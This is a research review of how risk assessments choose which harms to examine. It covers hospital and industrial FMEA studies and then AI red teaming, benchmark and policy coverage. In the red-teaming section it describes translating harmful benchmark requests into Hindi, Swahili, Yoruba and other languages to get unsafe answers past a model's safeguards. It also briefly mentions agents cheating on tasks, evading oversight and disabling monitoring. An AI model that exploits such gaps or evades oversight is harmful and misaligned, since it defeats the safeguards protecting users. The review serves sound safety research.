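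Dividing a category more finely doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual examples can lower them, so people who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" may think disease a less likely cause of death than people who read only "disease" do. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) points out that this contradicts support theory. An assessor who adds a few unusual examples to an "other" row to make readers take it seriously might lead them to take it less seriously.

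### From car trouble to new harms

These experiments used ordinary problems that people already understood. Any driver has heard of the ignition, so a single word on the page would have been enough to remind them of it. With a harm that has never happened, people may have nothing to remember, and neither a longer list nor an invitation to extend it is certain to help. The experiments may therefore understate how hard such omissions are to fix.

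In other ways, AI assessors are better placed than the students. They have weeks instead of minutes, they can look things up, and part of their job is to be suspicious. They also work in teams, while the participants judged alone. Colleagues with different training might notice branches that the others missed, or they might all settle on the first speaker's list.

The participants also judged a tree that somebody else had drawn, which makes them more like a manager or regulator who reads a risk assessment than the assessors who write it. The experiments are therefore fairly direct evidence that such readers will underrate what is missing, but weaker evidence about why assessors leave a harm off the list.

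Researchers could run the same test on AI harms without waiting for accident statistics, because the 1978 design only compares one group's answers with another's. They would give some assessors a full taxonomy and others a version with some categories removed, then ask both groups to divide a testing budget among the categories listed, including "other".

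## Comparisons of assessment teams and disciplines

If training decides which harms assessors notice, teams with different training should list different harms. Researchers have compared such lists, mostly in hospitals, and found that they differ, but lists from teams with similar training also differ. A difference between toxicologists' and psychologists' lists is therefore weak evidence that training matters unless it is compared with the difference between lists from two groups of toxicologists.

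### Two teams and two antibiotics

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams, each with members from several professions, from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Working separately, the teams used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose levels in the patient's blood need close monitoring.

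The two teams mapped much the same main steps, and each then listed about 50 possible failures. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), a summary of the 2009 results for medical laboratories, reports that only 17 failures appeared on both lists. If each list had exactly 50 entries, that is about a fifth of the 83 different failures the teams found. The teams did not agree on the five most serious failures, and their risk scores totaled 1,165 and 4,518. One team recommended 26 remedies and the other 39, with nine in common.

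Differences in profession can't easily explain a gap this large, because both teams mixed professions and worked for the same trust. The two hospitals may have had different routines. Individual experience probably mattered too, as did whatever someone happened to mention early in the first meeting.

To find failures that both teams had missed, Shebl and colleagues then searched three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of them. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports, and two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route. A team shouldn't need an unusual specialist to think of a missed dose.

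Incident reports are a poor standard for checking risk assessments, though. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. Omitted doses may be common in the reports partly because a gap on a drug chart is easy to spot.

The teams were also small and self-selected. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers, and 14 took part. The researchers later asked the other 56 to comment on the finished lists. Three replied, all senior doctors, and one pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

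### Matched teams with the same blind spot

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two teams that were more closely matched. Each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both assessed a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One team spent six hours on a version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on structured brainstorming, in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each task, and listed 61.

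Of the 72 risks on the FMEA list, 42 had no counterpart on the brainstorming list, and 33 of the 61 brainstormed risks had none on the FMEA list. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious had a full match. The method and the time available could explain some of the mismatch. The figures also depend on how similar two entries must be to count as a match. When two researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

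Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. The diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's control, and both teams' lists largely omitted communication with other services. The FMEA team asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood.

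Two teams with the same mix of professions disagreed about most individual risks but shared an omission that came from the diagram. Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate that there were about 190 risks in total, but more pharmacists with the same diagram would probably have added more entries about scheduling and paperwork. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that fall outside the scope and reviewing the record regularly to see whether the scope should change.

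### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

Industrial risk analysts have agreed more closely on the main hazards. In an EU project from 1998 to 2001, seven teams from six countries assessed the same ammonia storage site. They received the same documents, visited the site once and adopted some common assumptions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams chose scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but that all of them identified the most important hazardous events.

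The teams' frequency estimates were much further apart. The lowest estimate for a break in the connection between a tanker truck and the arm that unloads it was 1.5 in 10 million per year, and the highest was 3.7 in 1,000, about 25,000 times as high. Even so, the six teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that a list depends mainly on who writes it, but the conditions favoured agreement. Ammonia storage is an old technology with one dominant danger, a large leak of toxic gas. The organisers had excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so teams had little chance to differ by finding accidents with those causes. The "most important" events also came from the teams' own work, so they could not include an event that all seven missed.

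The project also provides little evidence about discipline. All the teams specialised in industrial risk, and they differed in nationality, employer, method and data at the same time.

### Three professions at two cancer centres

Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021) compared professions directly in a radiotherapy study, *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*. They asked 13 people at cancer centres in Detroit and Boston to assess a machine that irradiates a patient's whole body. The participants were medical physicists, who check the equipment and the doses; radiation oncologists, the doctors who prescribe treatment; and radiation therapists, who deliver it. The two centres jointly listed 87 possible failures, which the participants then scored separately. The study therefore compares how professions rank risks that are already on a list, but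 cannot show which profession would have noticed them.

Ahmed and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring failures for each group and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared entries divided by the number of different entries on the two lists:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two top-20 lists that share six entries contain 34 different ones, for an index of 18%.

| Groups compared | Entries shared by their top-20 lists |
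| --- | --- |
| All staff, Detroit and Boston | 6 |
| Same profession at the two centres | Physicists 9, oncologists 7, therapists 6 |
| Different professions in Detroit | Physicists and oncologists 13, oncologists and therapists 10, therapists and physicists 10 |
| Different professions in Boston | Physicists and oncologists 7, oncologists and therapists 9, therapists and physicists 6 |
| Detroit physicists, about two years apart | 16 |

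Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 87 failures would share about 4.6 entries on average (20 × 20 / 87), so six shared entries is barely more than chance. Members of the same profession at different centres shared 7.3 entries on average, and members of different professions at the same centre shared 9.2. On this evidence, working in the same place produces at least as much agreement as having the same training.

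Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap between the centres mainly to differences in procedure. For instance, Boston's staff ranked a corrupted dose-calculation spreadsheet first, while Detroit's staff ranked it much lower and thought they would be far more likely to catch the error. Detroit measured the dose on every patient during treatment, and Boston no longer did.

Profession had a clearer effect on the size of the scores. The physicists' scores differed from the oncologists' by 36 points on average and from the therapists' by 41, while oncologists and therapists differed by only 12.5. The widest gap was over programming the wrong treatment time, which Detroit's physicists scored at 420 and its therapists at 12.5. The physicists thought this happened 0.5% to 1% of the time, and the therapists thought 0.01% to 0.02%. Nobody had the data to settle who was right. Physicists oversee safety,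 so they may hear about more errors, but therapists program the machine.

There were only two or three people from each profession at each centre, so one unusually cautious physicist could shift the average. The oncologists also tended to leave failures in quality assurance unscored, which bears more directly on what people notice. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some staff may not have known about those parts of the process.

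### Who decides that an assessment happens

Harms can go unexamined because no one carries out an assessment. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) report introducing FMEA to the children's department of a Finnish university hospital, which had previously relied on incident reports. Over six months in 2024, 19 topics were proposed and teams completed assessments of eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others. In three cases the person responsible saw no need for an assessment, and one unit was interested but found no suitable process to assess.

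The person in charge of the unit or process always made the decision and invited the team. The aim was to mix professions, but only two of the eight teams included a physician. Three nurse managers and the researcher who led all the meetings assessed a change in the role of assistant nurse managers. Their remedies included a stronger role for the unit's physician, although no physician took part in the assessment.

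Only one team assessed each topic in Färlin‐Helin and colleagues' study, so it cannot show what other people would have listed. It was not a controlled trial, and the lead researcher worked in the department. The study does record how practical limits and a manager's judgement can settle the scope before anyone's training could affect it. Time was a bigger obstacle than the manager's judgement.

### Surveys of scientists

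Surveys reach far more people than team studies do, but they usually measure how serious respondents think a risk is, not which risks they think an assessment should include. In 1993 the political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith published a survey of about a thousand American scientists and engineers. Life scientists rated the risks of nuclear power and nuclear waste higher than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

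People at universities or in state and local government also saw more risk than people at federal organisations or private laboratories. A survey at a single point in time can't show whether training changes people's views or people choose training that suits the views they already hold. Someone worried about radiation, for example, may be less likely to choose a career in nuclear physics.

The same problem affects surveys of AI researchers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading the arguments may have made people worry, or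 those who were already worried may have sought them out.

### Changing who attacks the model

AI developers can choose who attacks their models, which let a Google DeepMind group run something close to an experiment in early 2024. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to make a chatbot break the rules of a safety policy. Some attempts aimed to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. The plan was for members of the targeted group to make half of these attempts and other people the rest. Members were not significantly more successful than non-members.

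Group membership did affect how people judged the resulting conversations. Members of the targeted group thought that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For other judges, the paper reports 39% in the table of results but 30% in the text, and doesn't explain the inconsistency. In the table, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

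Judges from the group seemed to flag indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes more often, while other judges seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. A panel with only one kind of judge would have left some of these conversations unflagged. But the comparison concerns identity, not profession, and every tester worked from assigned rules, so it offers little evidence about who would have thought of a missing rule.

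Weidinger and colleagues also sorted nearly 15,000 conversations by topic. The conversations came from STAR, two earlier red-teaming efforts (one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference), and real users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts.

| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
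| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Passwords and account security; stories | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25% |

Each red team concentrated on its own area, and none spent much time on the topic that users flagged most. STAR's testers mostly followed their instructions, which concentrated on bias. The other two efforts gave looser instructions, and Weidinger and colleagues say the testers in those efforts still clustered in areas the organisers had not singled out. This is consistent with people drifting towards what they know. But users may flag a useless answer as readily as a harmful one, so the 30% figure does not measure harm. The conversations also involved different models.

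The more recent *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, an approach familiar from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. They cared about how often attacks succeeded and how varied they were. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, a standard task in language processing, and measured how well their results matched labels people had agreed on in advance.

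The choice affected what they tested. Nineteen of the 22 studied single exchanges, in which a tester sends one prompt and reads one answer. The other three, including both people who took the content-detection approach, studied longer conversations. Single-prompt tests would miss the companion chatbot's effect on a lonely user, which builds up over weeks.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the two approaches to disciplinary training. Their figures suggest a looser connection, because 14 of the 22 interviewees described themselves as experts in language models or language processing and only two took the content-detection approach. They interviewed nobody from outside computing, so they had no psychologists or fraud investigators for comparison.

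The 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had more varied jobs. Six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two had joined government projects. The group included product managers and a specialist in risk and crisis management. Anyone comparing their findings would have to separate the effects of training from those of the employer.

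Recruitment also makes it harder to tell whether a team's discipline determines which risks it examines. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the initial decisions about what to test. The company then looks for suitable outsiders, who can broaden the plan. It prioritized natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. If a company hires chemists because it is worried about chemical weapons, and they then report chemical risks, the choice of subject came from the company's concern rather than the chemists' training.

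### The same prompts in six languages

Automated attackers now find more weaknesses than human red teamers on several standard benchmarks, and at lower cost. Gaikwad argues that this comparison only measures how well an attacker searches a fixed list of harms. If the list was designed with English speakers in a few Western countries in mind, a faster search will not reveal the harms to other people that it omits. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system.

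For example, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

To look for such a gap in AI, Gaikwad took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered the requests in English and the five other languages, and another model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out requests for copyrighted text because Llama could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics and so seemed safe when it was only incapable, which left 75 prompts in each language. Llama gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 to the 375 prompts in the other languages,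 with between five and eight in each.

If the 35 unsafe answers had fallen at random among all 450 prompts, the chance that none would be in English would be about 1 in 770. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the same 75 requests appear in every language, and a request that gets past the model's safeguards in all five translations counts five times. Of the 35 unsafe answers, 24 came from the 25 requests that include a passage of background text. Finding no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts is also compatible with a true rate of unsafe answers in English of up to about 5%.

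The probe can't separate the effects of scope from those of translation error. A clumsy translation may hide the harmful part of a request from the model, and the model that labels the answers may misread Yoruba. Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only those on which two translation programs broadly agreed, which changed the rate in any language by at most 2.4 percentage points. The labels had no similar check, and no Yoruba speaker read the answers. Gaikwad regards the results as a lower bound, because real users would add slang and local references that machine translation drops. That may be right, but wrong labels could also have inflated the count.

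Even if the gap is real, the probe used the same list of harms throughout, so it concerns the limit on language rather than a missing kind of harm. It also didn't vary who did the evaluating. Someone had to decide to look beyond English, but the probe then ran on a laptop in about two hours. Gaikwad cites STAR as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. STAR supports this claim for people who judge conversations, but not for people who attack the model.

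Some other evidence Gaikwad cites has similar problems. One automated method produced up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones, but this comparison changes both the language and the length. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 African experts, is more relevant to the argument because people with local knowledge chose what to ask.

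Gaikwad would count it as evidence against the theory if an automated attacker confined to an English list found locally specific harms as often as evaluators who know the place. A fair test would need several teams of local evaluators working on the same model, because with only one team, researchers could mistake the ordinary disagreement between any two groups for an effect of local knowledge.

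## What AI risk assessments cover and leave out

Several groups have measured the coverage of AI documents and sets of tests, meaning the share of harm categories on a reference list that each one addresses. Researchers, governments and developers neglect different harms, so a criticism that is right about developers' safety policies can be wrong about the benchmarks they use.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

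Much of this work uses *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a list that an MIT-led team compiled from other people's lists. The team searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked their authors for suggestions and followed citations in both directions. They started with 43 documents and had added another 22 by March 2025. From these 65 documents they extracted 1,612 risks, keeping to the original descriptions.

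To sort the risks, they took the existing classification that fitted best and revised it until it covered the whole database. The final version has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains.

No source covers all 24 risk subdomains. The average source covers eight, and the broadest covers 19. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of sources, privacy in 59%, and cyberattacks and weapons in 57%. AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, is the rarest subdomain, at 3%. Multi-agent risks, in which AI systems collude, clash or set off failures in one another, are the next rarest, at 5%. The loss of a shared view of reality appears in only 16% of sources, unequal performance across groups in 17%, and competitive dynamics, a race that pushes developers or countries to release unsafe systems, in 21%.

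These rankings depend on whether one counts sources or risks. Only about three sources discuss multi-agent risks, but they supplied roughly 50 entries, or 3% of the risks in the database. False or misleading information also accounts for 3% of the risks, but 37% of the sources discuss it.

### Governance documents

MIT has also used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, such as laws and bills, against the 24 subdomains. The fewest documents cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort (such as AI-generated music displacing musicians), power centralisation and environmental harm. The most documents cover security weaknesses in AI systems, followed by governance failure, unreliability, privacy and lack of transparency. Most are US federal documents, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The model also tended to overrate documents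 with language about governance, which may partly explain why governance failure ranks second.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used these ratings in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* to study 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They counted the documents that mention each risk and those that cover it in detail, typically with at least a paragraph on specific measures.

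| Subdomain | Share of repository sources | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 37% | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 36 (5%) | 7 |
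| Power centralisation | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 35% | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare | 3% | 0 | 0 |

AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both the repository's sources and the federal documents, so officials may not have come across them. That can't explain the neglect of power centralisation, which 41% of the repository's sources discuss. Federal documents mention about four subdomains each, compared with eight in risk taxonomies, so one would expect the shares to roughly halve, but only 3% of federal documents mention power centralisation.

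Officials may still be addressing some of these harms in other ways. The collection generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as older competition, labour and environmental laws. It also includes proposals that never became law, and it counts a minor bill the same as a major executive order.

### Does attention follow expert concern?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies add no new safeguards.

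The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities (a 21.5% chance of catastrophe), competitive dynamics (16.6%), cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%), power centralisation (18.0%) and false information (12.8%). Federal attention only partly matches this list. Officials often mention competitive dynamics but rarely discuss them in detail, and only one document covers power centralisation in detail. The figures for weapons are unclear because Hung and colleagues' tables put the definition of weapons under the label for fraud.

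The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The last three are among the least covered in the federal documents.

Hung and colleagues compared how many documents mention each economic sector with how vulnerable experts consider it. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention the sector, while 392 mention public administration. Banks already face extensive general regulation, which might explain some of the difference.

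The 10% figure refers to catastrophic harm, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the experts were not necessarily predicting mass death. Specialists may also overrate the dangers they study. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the 18 risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If they were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

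The severity scale also affects which risks look important. Overreliance on AI, which would include dependence on a companion chatbot, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them.

### What developers and outsiders publish

A law can mention a harm that nobody tests for. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined published evaluations of seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the detail on each impact from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough to understand the result).

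Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison probably favors outside evaluations, because Reuel and colleagues searched for them topic by topic. Such a high average suggests that a university paper on bias did not get a zero for omitting carbon emissions, as a developer's report would.

In developers' own reports, the average quarterly score for environmental costs fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025, and the average for bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6. These scores reflect detail, so a badly designed test could still get a 3 if it was described thoroughly. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders can't easily fill that gap because they don't know whom a developer hired. Developers and outsiders both gave the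 most consistent attention to sensitive content.

### What benchmarks test

The EU's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should check for.

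Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared that list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They checked a language model's labels against experts' labels on 597 questions, then used the model to label the full set. The model linked 104,640 questions to the tendency to state falsehoods and 56,249 to bias, but only 17 to CBRN weapons. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

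Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4%, to loss of control. Even that share overstates the coverage, since all but 31 of these questions concern misalignment with human values and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. More than half the questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test built from academic and professional exams, and many of its factual questions are labelled as tests for falsehoods. Prandi and colleagues mainly wanted benchmarks that large developers commonly report, which is reasonable for judging public evidence. But they left out evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which their own survey shows OpenAI and Anthropic use. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort, because one realistic scenario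 in which an AI agent could disable its monitoring may take longer to build than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, including loss of control. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and has results for 20 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, rates benchmark coverage as high for unsafe tool use and moderate for direct misuse and indirect prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

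Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure, and five test for problems that are familiar in other research but rare in safety testing. Only two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated. One of these used test questions written by language models, which revealed new kinds of failure.

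Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state which risks a benchmark covers and which it excludes, but they found that only 72 of 210 benchmarks (34%) did so explicitly.

### What developers promise to look for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median total score is 18%. The median score for identifying risks is 16%, with a range of 7% to 32%.

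Nine of the twelve developers monitor between two and four kinds of risk, typically chosen from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for explaining why they leave others out. OpenAI and Meta publish tests for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, measurable, severe, and instantaneous or irremediable. Read strictly, "measurable" would exclude many harms to relationships or culture, and "instantaneous or irremediable" would exclude many slow harms. Neither company explains which test each excluded category fails. Cohere, which has the lowest total score, says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because studies of them are methodologically immature.

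All twelve score between 0% and 10% on finding new categories of risk. None commits to using red-teaming results in its models of how harm could occur, and none publishes the severity and probability scores it would need to rank the risks it has identified.

The reviewers scored only written commitments, so the scores miss any searches for new risks that a company runs without having promised to. The scores also predate Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026. SaferAI, which carried out the review, had helped write G42's framework.

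### Present harms and catastrophes

Some critics of AI safety work complain that its preoccupation with catastrophe hides harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, fraud and exploitative working conditions. Prandi and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that tests concentrated on bias and factual errors create a false sense of security about losing control of AI systems.

Each complaint is largely right about a different set of documents. The safety frameworks include plans for dealing with biological weapons but very little on discrimination or jobs, and Reuel and colleagues also found thin reporting on social impact. The six benchmarks in Prandi and colleagues' study contain tens of thousands of questions on bias and none on evading human oversight. The repository's sources cover both kinds of risk, with discrimination appearing in 63% of them and AI systems that pursue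 their own goals in 48%.

The studies by Reuel and colleagues and by Prandi and colleagues don't measure how much testing developers do overall. Both leave out the evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which concentrate on severe risks. This hardly matters for Reuel and colleagues' study, because those evaluations are outside its subject, but in Prandi and colleagues' study it makes loss of control look more neglected than it is.

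It is harder to show that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Developers' environmental reporting had already fallen sharply by the time most of them published safety frameworks, and Reuel and colleagues blame commercial and political incentives, not a focus on catastrophe. A record of how a company divided its testing staff between the two kinds of harm before and after adopting a framework would be better evidence. Without such a record, bias and loss of control could both be getting too little attention for unrelated reasons.

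### The list behind the percentage

The share of risks an assessment covers depends heavily on the list it is compared with. By a rough match of headings, Gray Swan's nine risk areas cover at least three of the EU's four systemic risks (75% or more), but only about three of Reuel and colleagues' seven social impacts (43%), namely bias, sensitive content and privacy. Gray Swan has no heading for carbon emissions or labellers' pay, and evaluators could hardly measure either by sending prompts to a model.

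How a list divides harms also affects how much an assessment appears to cover. MIT's list divides discrimination and toxicity into three subdomains but puts cyberattacks and every kind of weapon in one. A developer with separate tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks would get credit for only one of the 24 subdomains. Several other subdomains, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, are causes of harm that could lead to almost anything else on the list.

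Nobody can know that a list like this is complete. Slattery and colleagues could include only harms already in a published classification. AI welfare appears in about two of their 65 sources. If they had missed those two, their list might have had no such category, and these counts would not have shown that none of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare. The documents could also omit a harm that no taxonomy includes, and these counts would not show it.

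A category can also be left out at a later step. The severity scale in the expert survey covered ten areas of harm, but none included harm to AI systems. The organisers told experts to adapt the human and civil rights column for this purpose, which the experts found difficult, and the published charts omit AI welfare.

### Too few prompts to find a rare harm

Even a category that appears on every list may get too few tests to reveal a rare harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result proves. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* prompts produce no harmful answer is:

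P(clean result) = (1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examines has 2,100.

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 | With 10,000 | With 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
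| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 10,000. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts for the first harm and 29,956 for the second. At best, 520 harmless answers show with 95% confidence that the harm occurs less than about once in 174 prompts.

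Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Say a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 or half that. The odds on the higher rate change by this factor:

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The probability that the higher rate is correct drops only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it would drop to about 7%. Kaur therefore argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, since they work well for common harms.

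Real benchmarks are weaker than the formula implies because designers often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in groups of ten and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The prompts may also be unlike what users send. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries and found clear differences, though one would expect ordinary conversations to differ from deliberate attacks.

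Skilled red teaming can provide much stronger evidence than a benchmark. Suppose an expert team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that if unsafe models gave a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 and acceptable models 1 time in 2,000. The team's success rates here are invented, and developers almost never report real ones. Kaur suggests estimating the rate for unsafe models by having the team attack a model already known to be dangerous. The rate for acceptable models matters just as much, because if a team breaks every model, its results can't show which ones are unsafe.

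If the companion chatbot gave a harmful reply in one of every 10,000 conversations and users held ten million conversations a day, 1,000 conversations a day would include a harmful reply. A test of 520 conversations would miss the problem 95% of the time.

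## How AI developers and governments set the scope

Testing a model with more prompts gives a developer better evidence about the harms on its list, but it doesn't add harms to the list. Developers and governments decide much of what goes on these lists, in published policies, codes and laws. Some of these documents give reasons for leaving a harm out, so readers can at least dispute the decision.

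### OpenAI's five criteria

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it creates a risk that meets all of these criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
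- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm of the size defined above.
- Net new: people could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

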